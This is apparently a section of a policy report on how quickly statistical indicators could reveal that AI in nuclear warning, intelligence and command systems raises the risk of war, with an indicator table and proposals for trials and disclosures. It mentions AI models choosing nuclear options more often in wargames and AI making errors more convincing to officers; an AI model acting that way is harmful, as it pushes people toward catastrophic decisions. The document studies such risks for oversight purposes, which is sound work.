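Detecting a doubling in the rate of events takes about 16 events, whether they happen weekly or once a decade. The danger of waiting for that many depends on how likely each one is to lead to war. If every near miss had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war among 16 would be 56% (1 − 0.95^16), and the war would probably come before the doubling could be detected. If each low-level false alarm had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of war among 16 would be about 0.2%. The best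 events to count are those that happen often, so that 16 accumulate quickly, and that are very unlikely to lead to war.

The absence of war is the slowest indicator. Barrett and colleagues checked their model against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no false alarm led to a war between the United States and Russia. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only an annual probability of such a war above about 8%. Their median estimate was 0.9%. If AI doubled that probability to 1.8%, the formula gives about 860 years to detect the change from the record of wars, but the first war would come after about 56 years on average.

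Ten years without war after AI enters nuclear systems would be only weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk. If AI had raised the annual risk from 1% to 5%, the chance of ten years without war would still be 60%, compared with 90% if the risk had stayed the same. The likelihood ratio of about 0.66 favours unchanged risk over increased risk, but a fivefold increase could easily go unnoticed.

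### The indicators compared

The accumulation times in the next table are for a ratio of 20 and a doubling of the rate, except where the table gives a different change in the rate. The estimate for alert levels uses three occasions that Barrett and colleagues list when American forces went to DEFCON 3 or higher, on a scale where 1 is the highest readiness: the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Three occasions in about 50 years is a rate of 0.06 a year, which gives an accumulation time of roughly 130 years. Lesser alerts are more common, but outsiders miss many of them.

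| Indicator | Publication lag | Accumulation time | Adverse reading | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models in wargames | Weeks to months | Days, since testers can repeat questions at will | New models choose nuclear options more often on the same questions | Changed prompts or rules |
| Experiments with people | About two years for Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey | Weeks to months of testing | Officers with AI accept more false warnings | Unrealistic tasks, unusual volunteers |
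| Low-level false alarms | Unlimited: no American counts since the mid-1980s | 5 weeks at 78 a year | More false alarms for the same number of real launches | New sensors or recording rules |
| False alarms that reach senior commanders | Two days to decades | 9 years at the 1977–83 rate | Officers pass on more alarms, or believe them for longer | International tension, conference rules |
| Intelligence errors caught before forces move | Unlimited: nobody publishes counts | 8 weeks at one a week | More errors per AI-assisted report | More careful checking |
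| Near misses | Days to decades | 78 years at one a decade | More errors that set forces moving | Wars, press interest in AI |
| Alert levels | Hours if leaders announce a change, otherwise unlimited | 130 years for high American alerts | Forces disperse after a rival shows that it can track them | Wars, expired treaties |
| Launch posture | A year to decades | One clear change can be enough | A machine gains the authority to release weapons | Fear of a rival's accurate missiles, distrust of officers |
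| Crisis channels | Days for a call in a public crisis, unlimited for routine tests | 21 years at one incident a year, for a fall from 75% to 50% | Rivals talk after fewer incidents | Political refusals |
| Commitments to human control | None for published texts, unlimited for secret breaches | One proven breach can be enough | A government weakens or breaks its promise | Diplomatic bargaining over wording |

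Tests on AI models are the only indicators that are quick in both columns, but they are also among the furthest from an actual nuclear crisis. A benchmark can show within a week that a new model recommends nuclear threats more often, but not whether any officer will read the recommendations.

### Warnings before, during and after deployment

Tests of AI models and experiments with people can reveal a problem before a military puts software into service. A failed test then causes a delay and costs some money. But these tests mostly measure the software and its users, so they would not show whether a rival fears it. Wargames like those of Schneider and colleagues, in which some teams faced an enemy who could disable their weapons, come closer to measuring fear, although the players knew the stakes weren't real.

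Once the software is in use, frequent minor errors are the best warning. The formula gives a rough idea of how long a trial should last. If a command post handles 78 false alarms a year, a three-month trial is about long enough to reveal a doubling or halving of that rate. If serious alarms occur only once a year, no practical trial would be long enough to detect such a change in their rate, so a military that judged new software only by serious alarms would in effect approve it without evidence.

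In a safer kind of trial, the military would run the new software beside the old system and hide the new software's output from commanders. Both would receive the same sensor data, so a busy month of missile tests could not explain a difference between them. This would remove the biggest weakness of the 1980 counts. It would not show whether officers would trust the new software too much, because they would never see what it recommends. To test that, the military would still need to plant false warnings on a separate system.

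Changes in nuclear posture usually reveal a problem too late to prevent the harm. By the time satellites photograph new silos, the decision to build them is years old, and withdrawing the AI that frightened the rival into building them would not remove them. The one exception is that a government that believes a rival's announcements about AI may disperse its launchers before the software works, so observers might see the reaction before the AI is deployed.

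It also takes a long time to collect enough near misses to estimate their rate, but a single one can help find a fault. After the ship incident, for example, the American military could start labelling AI-assisted reports without waiting for 15 more cases.

Commitments to human control are harder to rank by speed. A government might weaken the wording of its commitment before it deploys a system, which would give early warning, or it might keep the wording and secretly break the commitment.

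### Disclosures that would save the most time

Publishing counts of low-level false alarms would probably do more than any other disclosure to help the public learn of a problem sooner. The data should already exist, and the only obstacle is secrecy. If the rate of false alarms doubled in January, warning staff could detect it by early February. The public would learn of it in April if totals were published quarterly, or around the following January if they were published annually. A government that considers the counts too sensitive could instead publish the percentage change and state whether it had passed a limit announced in advance.

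Logging intelligence errors that staff catch early would help in a similar way. Detecting a doubling in near misses takes 78 years if they occur once a decade, while detecting a doubling in errors caught before forces move takes eight weeks if there is perhaps one a week. These errors can stand in for near misses only if the share of errors that go on to move forces stays about the same, and AI could raise that share by making the remaining errors more convincing.

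Even if the public heard of every near miss the same day, measuring a trend would still take decades. Faster news would help people fix faults sooner and find out how much the press misses. Within four days of CNN's story about the ship, three senior Democratic senators had asked for inspectors general to investigate that incident and the Minab strike, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also wanted the inspectors to look for other significant, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting and to publish more of their findings. If inspectors found nine undisclosed failures for every one in the press, outsiders would know that press reports covered about a tenth of the total.

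Closed-door briefings would inform legislators, but the public would not learn of a problem any sooner. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the ranking members of two House committees requested one in October. Their questions covered vendor contracts, cybersecurity and the rules for keeping AI-related documents. Those rules matter because if the military deletes a chatbot's logs, no later inquiry can establish what the analyst asked or how the software responded, and those facts will never become public.

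Other information became harder to get in 2026. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for classified systems but given virtually no details of the contracts. Those details would help outsiders estimate AI exposure, without which they could detect a rise in errors but not connect it to AI. In August, the office objected that the Pentagon had withdrawn unclassified weapons-test reports from public view. Such reports can reveal a fault before anyone relies on the system.

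AI companies can sometimes publish evidence of misuse sooner than governments because they don't have to wait for a government to declassify it. Schuler reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was tracking American naval forces with its Claude models and public data. But companies may see much less of what happens on classified military networks.

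A baseline has to be recorded before AI is introduced, because no later disclosure can supply it. NORAD kept no records of equipment errors before June 1980, so nobody will ever know whether that year was unusual. Militaries about to introduce AI into missile warning or intelligence can still count their errors for a year or two beforehand. Even if they kept the counts secret for a decade, errors before and after the introduction of AI could be compared once the counts were released.
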